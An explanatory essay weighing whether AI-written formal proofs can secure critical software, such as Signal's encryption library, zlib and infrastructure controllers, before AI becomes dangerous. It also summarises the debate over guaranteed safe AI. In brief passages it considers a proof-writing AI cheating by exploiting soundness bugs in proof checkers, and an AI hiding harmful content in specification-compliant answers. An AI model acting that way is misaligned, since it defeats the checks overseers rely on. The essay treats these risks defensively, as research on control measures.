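# Whether AI Can Formally Verify Critical Systems Before AI Becomes Dangerous

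## What it means for verification to arrive before danger

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system covers, whereas ordinary testing runs the system on only some cases. Computer scientists worked out the basic methods for software in the late 1960s, but the proofs took so much expert labour that few programs were ever verified. This is changing because AI systems can now write many of the proofs.

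AI systems are also getting better at breaking into software. The question is whether proofs will protect the systems people depend on before AI can do catastrophic damage to them. A commenter on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* framed the issue in roughly these terms. The commenter expected much stronger adversaries and much more mathematical AI over the same decade, and conceded that the transition between the two might bring "great hardship and loss of life".

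People who argue about the answer often mean different things by "verification", "danger" and "arrive". A very small program is enough to explain "verification".

### A routine that copies n bytes

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory (a *buffer*), and a routine copies n bytes from an incoming message into it. If n is larger than 64, the copy runs over the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever the program keeps next door. An attacker who controls the message can sometimes use this to take over the program. So the programmer adds a check. Each message also has an 8-byte header, and she happens to write the check in terms of the total length:

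```
copy(message, n):
    if n + 8 > 72: refuse
    for i from 0 to n - 1:
        buffer[i] = message[i]
```

A tester tries n = 0, 1, 63, 64, 65 and 1,000. The routine correctly copies the first four and rejects the last two.

There is still a bug. Say the machine stores n as a 32-bit number, which runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps around to zero like an odometer. For the eight largest values of n, the sum n + 8 wraps to something between 0 and 7, the check lets it through, and the routine tries to put about four billion bytes into a space for 64. A million randomly chosen tests would have roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting one of those eight values. (In this toy case a computer could simply try all four billion. With 64-bit numbers, at a billion tests per second, that would take more than 500 years.)

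A proof needs a *specification*, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here is one:

$$\text{for all } n \text{ and } i:\quad \text{copy writes to buffer}[i] \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le i < 64.$$

Anyone who tries to prove this about the routine above gets stuck at the step from "n + 8 is at most 72" to "n is at most 64". That step is valid for ordinary numbers but not for numbers that wrap, which is the bug. If the programmer changes the check to "n > 64", the proof goes through in two cases. When n is above 64, the routine rejects it and writes nothing. When n is 64 or less, the routine writes to positions 0 through n − 1, and n − 1 is at most 63. These cases cover every value of n without anyone running the program. Lecture notes from MIT report a similar result at industrial scale, where proofs about Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what, turned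 up bugs that testing had missed.

The specification above restricts writes but not reads. Suppose an attacker sends a message that is 5 bytes long and claims that n is 64. The claimed length passes the routine's check, and the routine fills the buffer without writing outside it, so the theorem remains true. But 59 of the copied bytes came from memory beyond the end of the message, and they could be part of someone's password. If the program then sends the buffer back as a reply, the attacker can read them.

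A second clause can repair this by allowing the routine to read message[i] only when i is smaller than the message's real length. The corrected routine fails this specification until the programmer adds a second check. A routine that refuses every message would still satisfy both clauses, so a useful specification must also require that an acceptable message ends up in the buffer unchanged.

This is close to what went wrong in Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. CodeQL's *Use of a version of OpenSSL with Heartbleed* shows the line responsible, which copied as many bytes into the reply as the remote request specified. No code compared that number with the size of the request. According to NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, each exploit could read up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory. A proof that OpenSSL never writes out of bounds would not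 have ruled out Heartbleed, because Heartbleed was an out-of-bounds read. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* still ranks out-of-bounds writes fifth and out-of-bounds reads eighth.

### What a proof leaves to trust

The two-case proof above fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real software can run to millions of lines that no person will read. Engineers rely instead on a *proof checker*, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Most recent AI work on formal proof uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes a core of a few thousand lines that checks every proof without relying on the AI to be trustworthy. As long as the checker works, a false theorem will not pass, even if the AI guesses, makes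 mistakes or tries to cheat while searching for a proof.

The checker can itself have bugs, though. Lean (2026) announced in July that it had fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the checker to accept any statement, even a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a different bug, since patched, to get Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The usual remedy is to run the same proof through independently written checkers, but this gives limited protection against deliberate cheating. One such checker did not have the July flaw, but the researcher who found the flaw showed that a single fake proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the second checker. An accidental error is much less likely to trigger bugs in both checkers at once.

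The checker is one part of the *trusted base*, which is everything people must trust without proof. The trusted base also includes the specification and the model of the machine. For example, suppose someone models n in the earlier faulty check "n + 8 > 72" as an ordinary number that never wraps. The faulty routine then satisfies the specification, and a correct checker will accept the proof even though the program fails on a real machine.

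The best-known worked example of a trusted base is that of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost program, which keeps all the others apart). Klein (2009) announced a proof that its C code matches its specification, which also rules out buffer overflows. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still depends on about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as its model predicts, and devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. seL4's confidentiality proof also does not cover timing leaks. The page advises readers to worry about these items much more than about the proof checker, and the evidence so far mostly supports that advice.

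One piece of this evidence concerns zlib, a compression library that countless systems include. In an experiment that de Moura describes, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then set an AI agent on the rewritten library with tools that bombard a program with malformed input. After about 106 million runs, the agent had found no memory error in the Lean application code. It had found two problems elsewhere:

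- a crash in the part that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything;
- a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code underneath every Lean program, where adding 24 to a very large requested size wrapped around to a small number.

The second is the toy bug from above, in the trusted base of a proved program. The main theorem also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor made.

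The proofs still have value. A trusted base is useful because it is small compared with what rests on it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports on AI agents at Google DeepMind that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Those proofs rest on a trusted base of about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, which people can plausibly review.

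### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The routine's specification refers only to what happens in memory. Many requirements that people care about refer to the world outside the computer, for example that a self-driving car does not hit anyone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general scheme for such cases, with three components:

1. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
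2. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

In the buffer example, the world model is the description of the machine's memory and arithmetic, and the assumption that an attacker can choose both the message and n. The safety specification is the rule about writes and, after the repair, reads. The verifier is Lean or a similar tool.

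Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in all possible worlds and no model is needed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. Specifications run from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The buffer rule, a hand-written rule for a limited property, would be at level 3 of 7. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1 and formal proof at level 9. Strong guarantees require level 8 or above, so the scheme allows guarantees weaker than proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

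When a system is proven safe relative to a world model, its safety in reality still depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $k$ steps, the system stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^k$, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $k = 1000$, that guarantees only about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. They reply to critics that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. This seems right, but being able to inspect the assumptions doesn't make them more accurate, and accurate ones are far easier to find for a processor than for a human body or an economy.

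### What the proofs are for, and what counts as danger

Formal verification has two different uses in discussions of AI risk. One is to secure the systems that an AI, or people using one, might attack, such as operating systems, encryption libraries and the controllers of power stations. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues for this use, but warns that AI can remove only some of the practical barriers. The attacking AI's inner workings and goals make no difference here, because the theorem is about the program under attack.

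The other use is to certify what an AI produces, such as code, a design or a plan for running an electricity grid, before anyone acts on it. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British research funder ARIA, says that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible and suggests using such an AI to develop specifications and then solutions that people can certify. The two uses overlap when an AI writes a replacement for a vulnerable program and proves it correct, as with zlib. But the question of whether verification arrives before danger is mostly about securing the systems under attack, and succeeding at that would not show whether anyone can certify an AI's advice on other subjects, such as medicine.

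*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term *dangerous capabilities* for skills such as deception, cyber offence and weapons design, and distinguishes a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Here, a dangerous capability means an AI ability that could cause or greatly assist catastrophic harm, chiefly through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or autonomous action against human intent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, offers a concrete threshold for "catastrophic". According to a California State Assembly analysis, that threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

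The date when AI becomes dangerous depends on the threshold chosen for danger. Some AI systems can already find exploitable bugs, which is an offensive skill, but this doesn't establish whether any of them could cause a billion dollars of damage. Proofs about software also don't directly address the danger of an AI that explains how to culture a pathogen.

### Three dates

"Arrives" is the most slippery word of the lot, because verification can arrive on at least three dates:

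- The **capability date** is when an AI can do the verification in a trial.
- The **proof date** is when a proof exists for a system that people depend on.
- The **deployment date** is when the proved version is in use.

The zlib experiment, which de Moura published in February 2026, shows that AI could verify software of about that difficulty by then. Its theorems are about a new version of zlib written in Lean, so they don't verify the C original that other systems run.

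Signal's encryption code can more plausibly be given a proof date, November 10, 2026, because Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on the unmodified code of the library that the app uses. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The proofs cover only a test program built around the library for one-to-one messaging, and not the rest of the library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Because the code was already in use, deployment could follow quickly. The developers would still have to redo the affected proofs whenever they change the code.

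Elsewhere, the gap between proof and deployment can be very long. The seL4 proof dates from 2009. Sixteen years later, Kleppmann (2025) observed in *Prediction* that research projects still accounted for most formal verification and that it was uncommon among industrial engineers, even those who build medical devices and aircraft.

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether verification came before danger, because they count different dates. Suppose an AI can verify the kind of software used in water-treatment controllers in 2027, a proof for a particular controller exists in 2028, and most utilities have installed the proved version by 2033. Suppose also that an AI able to cause a catastrophe by attacking such controllers appears in 2029. Verification then arrives two years before danger if we count from when an AI can verify such software, but four years after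 it if we count from when most utilities have installed the proved version.

De Moura holds that the barrier to verified software is "no longer AI capability", and names the tools and libraries around the AI as the remaining bottleneck. Three months later, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* stated that the ability to verify software "has not kept pace" with AI's ability to write it. Both can be right, because de Moura is talking about what an AI can do in a trial, while ARIA is comparing the amount of software that AI produces with the amount that anyone can check. De Moura grants in the same essay that the gap between zlib and a fully verified set of critical software is real.

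Even people who both mean the deployment date can differ by a decade over when it will come. Protection depends on that date, because an attacker faces whatever version is actually running. The capability date matters mainly as a sign of how soon the other two could follow.

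## The view that AI will verify critical systems in time

Optimists about verification think that the long gap between proof and deployment is mostly due to the labour required, and that AI can increasingly supply that labour. Kleppmann, for example, predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream.

Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't protect anyone by itself, because the same progress in AI also makes attacks easier. Optimists must also claim that proofs help defenders more than a similar improvement in AI helps attackers.

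### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for both claims before AI could do much of the verification work. Their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, is mainly about controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think roughly as well as people, or better, in all areas. But most of their argument applies just as well to protecting an ordinary program from an AI attacker.

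The argument starts from the fact that even a superhuman attacker can't find an exception to a proven theorem. The proof about the repaired copy routine covers every n, so an attacker can't defeat it by choosing an n that nobody else would think to try. The attacker can still succeed by breaking an assumption behind the proof, for instance by making a memory chip misbehave.

Tegmark and Omohundro then argue that a system without a safety proof is seriously at risk. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have only finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may well find.

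Tegmark and Omohundro are right that any safe program on a finite machine can in principle be proved safe. One could check every reachable state and either find a violation or finish with an extremely long proof. But many programs that nobody has proved safe could still be safe, because a proof may exist that nobody has written. Their more modest point is more convincing: without a proof, people have to rely on evidence of safety, which a clever adversary can manipulate.

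The next step is about cost. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. If each position could hold one of two symbols, there would be $2^{40}$ candidates of length 40, or about a trillion. Suppose an AI guesses a useful statement halfway along, so that it can search for two proofs of length 20 instead. Then it has only

$$2^{20} + 2^{20} \approx 2 \text{ million}$$

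candidates to try. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at guessing such intermediate statements, since good programmers already have an informal argument for why each piece of a program works. The checker doesn't have to guess anything. They cite one for a formal language called Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python, and whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

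Because checking a proof takes so little computation, nobody has to trust the AI that searches for one. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people keep control of the specification, with AI help to make it complete. An AI writes the program and the proof, but it may not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro call a program with its proof attached *proof-carrying code*, a term from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A device checks the proof before it runs the program.

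Finally, they want secure hardware to enforce all this. Processors would run only code that comes with a proof, and devices called *provable contracts* would check a proof before letting a drone fly or a DNA synthesizer start. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

The difficulty of writing the specifications varies enormously across this list. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who reads a password out of memory, as Heartbleed allowed, can then log in with valid credentials without violating this specification. It needs another clause about keeping secrets. Experts can write such clauses, as seL4's confidentiality proof shows, but doing so takes more thought than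 the one-sentence version suggests.

### How close the tools were

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI powerful enough to verify software for their purposes didn't exist yet. Their evidence that such AI was close came largely from mathematics, where an OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system had proved 82.6% in 2022.

Two years later, Tegmark (2025) reported figures for software in *Provably Safe AI*. When people supplied both the program and the specification, AI's success rate at proving the program correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When people supplied only the specification, AI succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% of the time in Rust and 27% of the time in Lean. Some of this difference may come from the tools, since Dafny fills in parts of the proof automatically. These figures are evidence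 about the capability date for problems like those tested, but they don't show that AI could verify an operating system.

In a more ambitious part of the plan, Tegmark and Omohundro want most of the powerful AI systems in use to be verified conventional programs, with the knowledge inside neural networks extracted into code. They worry that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could write out all of its own knowledge, which some researchers think would be too late. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network from the inside.

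Tegmark now conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge. If he is right, this method works best when the danger is greatest. Securing an encryption library doesn't require extracting anything from a neural network, so the case for defending ordinary software holds even if the conjecture is false.

### Why a proof favours the defender

Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and its developers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, independently of the others. They will miss five on average, and the probability that they miss none is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. An attacker needs only one missed flaw. If better AI raises the developers' chance of fixing each flaw to 99%, they still have only a 37% chance of fixing all 100, and by then the attackers have better AI too.

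Now suppose that 60 of the 100 flaws are out-of-bounds reads and writes. To prove that the program never reads or writes out of bounds, the developers must remove all 60, including those that nobody had noticed. A much better AI five years later wouldn't help an attacker find flaws of this kind, because there would be none left. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, calls such a proof "the last patch you need". This is a bit too strong, since proofs need upkeep as the code changes, but inexpensive AI proofs would make that much less of a burden.

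Some practical evidence supports the defender's advantage. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had researchers use proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software, then brought in expert teams, who failed to break it (Defense One, 2025). The proofs already ruled out certain attacks within their model, so the exercise tested everything else, including the trusted base, but only against human attackers.

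The other 40 flaws in the example still matter. If attackers are good at finding flaws, a program with 40 is about as easy to take over as one with 100, so proofs scattered around a system may add very little security. They add much more when they cover a boundary that an attack has to cross.

A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post by a supporter of formal methods, gives the example of a sandbox, which isolates untrusted programs. The specification, that no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside it, fits in one sentence even though the underlying operating system is enormous. A proof that the sandbox meets this specification would protect those files from tampering no matter how many flaws the programs inside had.

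### Omohundro's answers to critics

Omohundro's replies to objections make the view narrower and more plausible. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he answers the common objection that general verification is impossible because no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. He replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design programs so that their proofs are manageable. This works for new software, but it favours replacing old code over verifying it, which makes deployment harder. Omohundro expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable.

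Critics also doubt that mathematics can guarantee much about the physical world. Omohundro responds that engineers have precise rules for building bridges, and bridges rarely collapse. An AI could design a bridge and attach a Lean proof that the design follows the rules. That would be useful, but confidence in the rules themselves would still come from experiments and experience. Most of that experience is with weather and traffic, not with deliberate attacks by an intelligent opponent.

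Omohundro has conceded the most on DNA synthesis. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed this. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesizer would only have to check that a requested sequence is on the list, which is far easier to prove. However, the 2023 paper did describe biochemical design AI that refuses to produce anything not "provably safe for humans", so he seems to have replaced the original proposal with a better one.

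Omohundro now focuses mainly on infrastructure, meaning the software, hardware and institutions that an AI might attack. *Regulating AGI* discusses memory chips in which certain access patterns flip stored bits. Replacing all those chips would be expensive, so he suggests that AI generate code with a proof that the code never uses those patterns. Such a proof can work around a known flaw in the trusted base, but not flaws that nobody has discovered.

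Omohundro is much less optimistic about timing than about the mathematics. In the 2024 discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he reported that several experts expected AI to match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and he believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. But he wrote that the massive change needed would apparently come only after large-scale AI attacks had begun, and he conceded that the transition might bring great loss of life. In *Regulating AGI* he cites, without disputing it, a review's forecast that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

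Even a leading advocate of the view expects deployment to come too late for some systems. He advises drawing up detailed plans now, so that people can build provably safe infrastructure quickly once attacks create demand for it.

Others want to start sooner. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving called for more ambition in verifying software, and 2027 dates for verifying compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips are attributed to him. Because these dates accompany a call for ambition, they could easily be goals and shouldn't count as forecasts. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, from the same month, asks whether AI-enabled formal methods are ready for a "Y2K-scale effort", a reference to the worldwide repair of software dates before the year 2000. ARIA is offering teams £20 million to find out, which suggests that it considers the question open.

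### What the view has to assume

For proofs to protect critical systems in time, at least four things have to be true, and evidence can bear on each of them:

1. AI must become able to prove things about large, real programs well before it can attack them with catastrophic results. Reaching both abilities on the same day wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can start immediately and a defender still has to do the work. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that offence is structurally easier and will stay ahead for at least a while.

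2. Somebody must be able to say what the software is supposed to do. The same post warns that for old software, much of this knowledge sits in emails, bug reports and folklore, so an AI that rewrites a program may drop behaviour it never knew was intended. In the comments, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives an optimistic answer. Instead of reconstructing the requirements of one controller in a nuclear power plant, AI should redesign the whole plant around a simpler requirement, to produce electricity safely. This would make the specification problem easier and the deployment problem much worse, since a utility can replace a controller far sooner than a power plant.

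3. The trusted base must hold up against AI. The post's author used an AI model built for cyber work to look for flaws in several popular verification tools, and found confirmed soundness bugs, which can let a tool accept something false, in all but one of them. An outside attacker usually can't exploit such a bug directly, because developers run the checker before they release the program. The risk comes mainly from an AI that writes the proofs and wants to cheat.

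4. Organizations must install the verified versions and keep the proofs up to date. A Strange Attractor counts failure to adopt verified code among the three main obstacles, along with cost and missing tools. (Old languages such as COBOL may lack even a precise mathematical definition of what their programs mean.) Medical devices need regulatory approval for software updates, and some operators would rather put up with continuous attacks than shut a system down to patch it.

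## The view that dangerous capabilities come first, or that proofs will miss the main threats

Sceptics of verification make at least three different claims. Some think attackers will be ready before defenders are. Others think proofs can't cover the most serious threats, no matter how early the proofs arrive. And some think that even where a proof is possible, the effort would do more good elsewhere. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

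### Attackers can start straight away

The argument about time is that attackers get a head start even when both sides have equally good AI, because defenders still need a specification, a proof and a rollout. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that hardening existing software this way would be very expensive and would have to happen very quickly. Max von Hippel, who writes about formal methods, expects open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to stay close behind the best closed ones, until an average teenager with a few hundred dollars can pull off large heists.

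These premises seem right, but they don't quite establish that danger comes first, because the capability date could still be early enough to leave time for the rollout. A catastrophe also usually takes more than the one flaw needed to break into a program. For example, an attacker who gets into a water utility's billing system still has to reach the pumps.

Proofs can still be useful even if dangerous AI comes first. Suppose 100 utilities install verified controllers at a steady rate of 25 a year from the start of 2030, and an AI that can attack the old controllers appears at the start of 2031. At that point, 75 utilities are still exposed. That number falls to zero over the next three years, for a total of about 113 utility-years of exposure. If no utility had installed verified controllers, the total over those three years would have been 300. This reduction is much less reassuring if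 a single successful attack would be a catastrophe.

Galois hopes that proofs at scale will end the race to patch flaws, but attackers could still lead for the first several years.

### Dickson's argument about coverage

Even a proof finished before AI becomes dangerous could be about the wrong thing. Andrew Dickson argues this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay directed at Tegmark and Omohundro and at Dalrymple and colleagues.

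One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars safely in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out bugs in the design of an onboard computer system, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for around 20% of the risk. If each failure has a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

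His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A proof about the physical world needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of it.
2. The worst AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about how things start out. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one-millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.
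4. AI won't solve this soon. It helps with proving, but most of the difficulty is in the modelling, and an AGI would just add more expert-level workers to problems that have already absorbed millions of hours of expert work.

Dickson concludes that nobody will have strong proofs against the major AI threats in the near term, and that people should look beyond formal verification for solutions.

### Do guarantees need precise models?

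The weak point of this objection is its assumption that a guarantee needs a precise model. Nora Ammann, who defends the guaranteed safe AI framework, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a very imprecise model can still support a guarantee if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for some things that can't.

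For example, a car moving at speed $v$ that brakes immediately will stop within a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $\mu$ measures the road's grip. Nobody knows $\mu$ exactly for the next stretch of road. But if it is at least 0.3, a car going at 20 metres per second will stop within 68 metres. A controller that always keeps 70 metres clear therefore won't hit a stationary obstacle on any such road, wet or dry. This guarantee doesn't require a simulation of the tarmac, so Dickson can't get from "exact prediction is impossible" to "guarantees are impossible".

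However, on ice $\mu$ can be 0.1, and then the car needs about 204 metres to stop. The engineer can lower the assumed grip to 0.1, but then the car has to keep 204 metres clear everywhere. If she tries to allow for every conceivable surface, the car may not be able to drive at all. So the disagreement is about whether there are assumptions loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. Such assumptions clearly exist for braking. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the framework, thinks they don't exist for most of the things people worry about with AI, and in a comment on Ammann's post he called the claim that they do "risible".

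Ammann says that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She concedes that this is too hard today and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Dickson notes that someone might instead use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which a check on how viruses enter cells would miss.

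Dickson also complains that advocates promise failure rates of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish a bound, such as "at most a 1% chance of overheating". That's correct, but Dickson has a good answer, which is that a 1% bound isn't very useful when someone is trying to cause the failure. Probabilistic bounds are much more useful against bad weather than against an attacker who can keep trying. If a DNA synthesizer has up to a 1% chance of producing a pathogen on each independent attempt, 100 attempts could have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

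Ammann has the better argument on another of his objections, that guarantees will hold only for short periods. She describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one and a simple backup. The proof only needs to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the advanced controller's next couple of steps. In the braking example, the check is whether the car could still stop if the brakes came on a moment later. Repeating this check can keep the car safe for a whole journey, even though each proof covers no more than a few seconds.

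The claim that AGI wouldn't help is partly right. A hundred thousand copies of an expert-level AI would do ten million hours of work in 100 hours, so we can't infer much from the amount of work people have already done. But many of the missing facts about human biology have to come from experiments, and adding more AIs wouldn't speed those up by the same factor. Ammann expects AI to help experts write models and find mistakes in them, which seems plausible where the underlying science already exists.

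Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, and agrees that this requires trusting the hardware. The problem is fairly mild for ordinary software, since a utility can compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the program it installed with that of the verified program.

### Dickson and Ammann mostly agree about infrastructure

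Dickson wants people to keep verifying code, because AI may soon run power plants and water treatment facilities. His only objection is to the claim that bug-free code amounts to safe behaviour in the physical world. Ammann thinks the framework suits things like electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She expects it to matter first by securing critical infrastructure. ARIA has since moved in a similar direction, after deciding that timely international agreement on a *gatekeeper* (a checker that lets an AI's output through only if it comes with a valid proof) had become less likely.

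Dickson's argument is strong against proving that an AI will do no harm, but much weaker against proving that an AI can't break into a particular system. A commenter on his essay explains the difference. A programmer can prove that her own program resists attack. But to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that sets off an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, she would have to cover every system the program might ever contact. It is far easier for the database's owner to prove that no series of requests can corrupt the database.

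Another commenter on Ammann's post said that better software security would be great but "it's not really an AI safety agenda". Someone answered that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so any plan that relies on controlling a powerful AI also relies on computer security. That is a convincing reason to count security as part of AI safety, but it doesn't apply to the threat of someone getting help with a biological weapon from an AI they obtained legitimately.

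### Hatfield-Dodds's argument about value

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, an October 2024 talk, he says he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of a portfolio, but he objects to exaggerated claims about it.

Part of this complaint concerns proofs about neural networks. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Assuming exact arithmetic would make the problem easier, but the conclusions wouldn't apply to the real model, which rounds its numbers. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with this. They would leave the network unverified and check its outputs with a gatekeeper.

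Hatfield-Dodds's more important argument is that relying on a world model only moves the difficulty, because somebody has to establish that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if the difficulty is still about as large after it has been moved. For the copy routine, it is smaller. The threat model is just that an attacker can choose n. Writing that down didn't reveal that n + 8 could wrap around to a small number, but attempting a proof did. The Signal proofs also moved the difficulty into something much smaller, a trusted base that people can plausibly review. But a proof about the effect of a DNA sequence on the human body would have to assume nearly everything that anyone wanted to know, and Hatfield-Dodds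 is right that it would add little.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the risks of general AI by using it only to write verified tools. Explicit software won't match machine learning at everything, so people will keep using machine learning where it works better. A tool that gives good advice also becomes an agent as soon as somebody puts it in a loop and carries out each suggestion. This seems right, and it's a good reason not to treat verification as a substitute for other AI safety work, but it isn't an argument against verified infrastructure.

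An AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that satisfies the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If there were 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice among them could carry ten bits. But most useful programs and designs have an enormous number of acceptable versions. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet the uniqueness requirement, and it's hard to see how the fraction could be large.

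In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when arguing that it is important. This is probably the fairest criticism of the whole literature. He also called the approach "vaporware", and someone responded that the main paper was less than a year old.

He also bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of that paper that, by the end of 2026, nobody would have formally verified a design for a mechanical lock that can't be picked and made at least three working copies. If someone does, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one. These odds make sense only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. The bet is a good test of proofs about physical objects, but he could easily win it even if AI had verified a great deal of software.

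### Dougherty's middle view

Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026), mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's talk but still works on guaranteed safe AI. He thinks of proofs as one slice in the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Dougherty argues that a proof leaves no holes between the program and the specification. Proofs about each component and the connections between them confine the remaining errors to places where the model or specification doesn't match the world. Attackers can still exploit those mismatches, along with *side channels* such as timing and power consumption. He has given up on proving that an AI itself is correct and wants to harden the systems around it instead.

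Suppose testing and proofs each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get through, but if they fail on the same attacks, 10% do. There is some reason to hope for independence, because testing misses inputs that nobody tried, whereas proofs miss things that nobody specified. In the zlib experiment, the two bugs that random testing found were both in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Still, 1% is too optimistic for an intelligent attacker, who will look for an attack that both methods miss.

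Dougherty observed that if people accept this picture, "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer. Ammann answered that the picture didn't match how she thought of the approach, and another commenter suggested that she might accept it as a description of the whole portfolio of safety measures. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because Ammann also wants monitoring and backup systems. Hatfield-Dodds is mistaken in saying that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A guarantee about braking, for example, depends on the road's grip, so the car should measure the grip and slow down when it is lower than the proof assumed.

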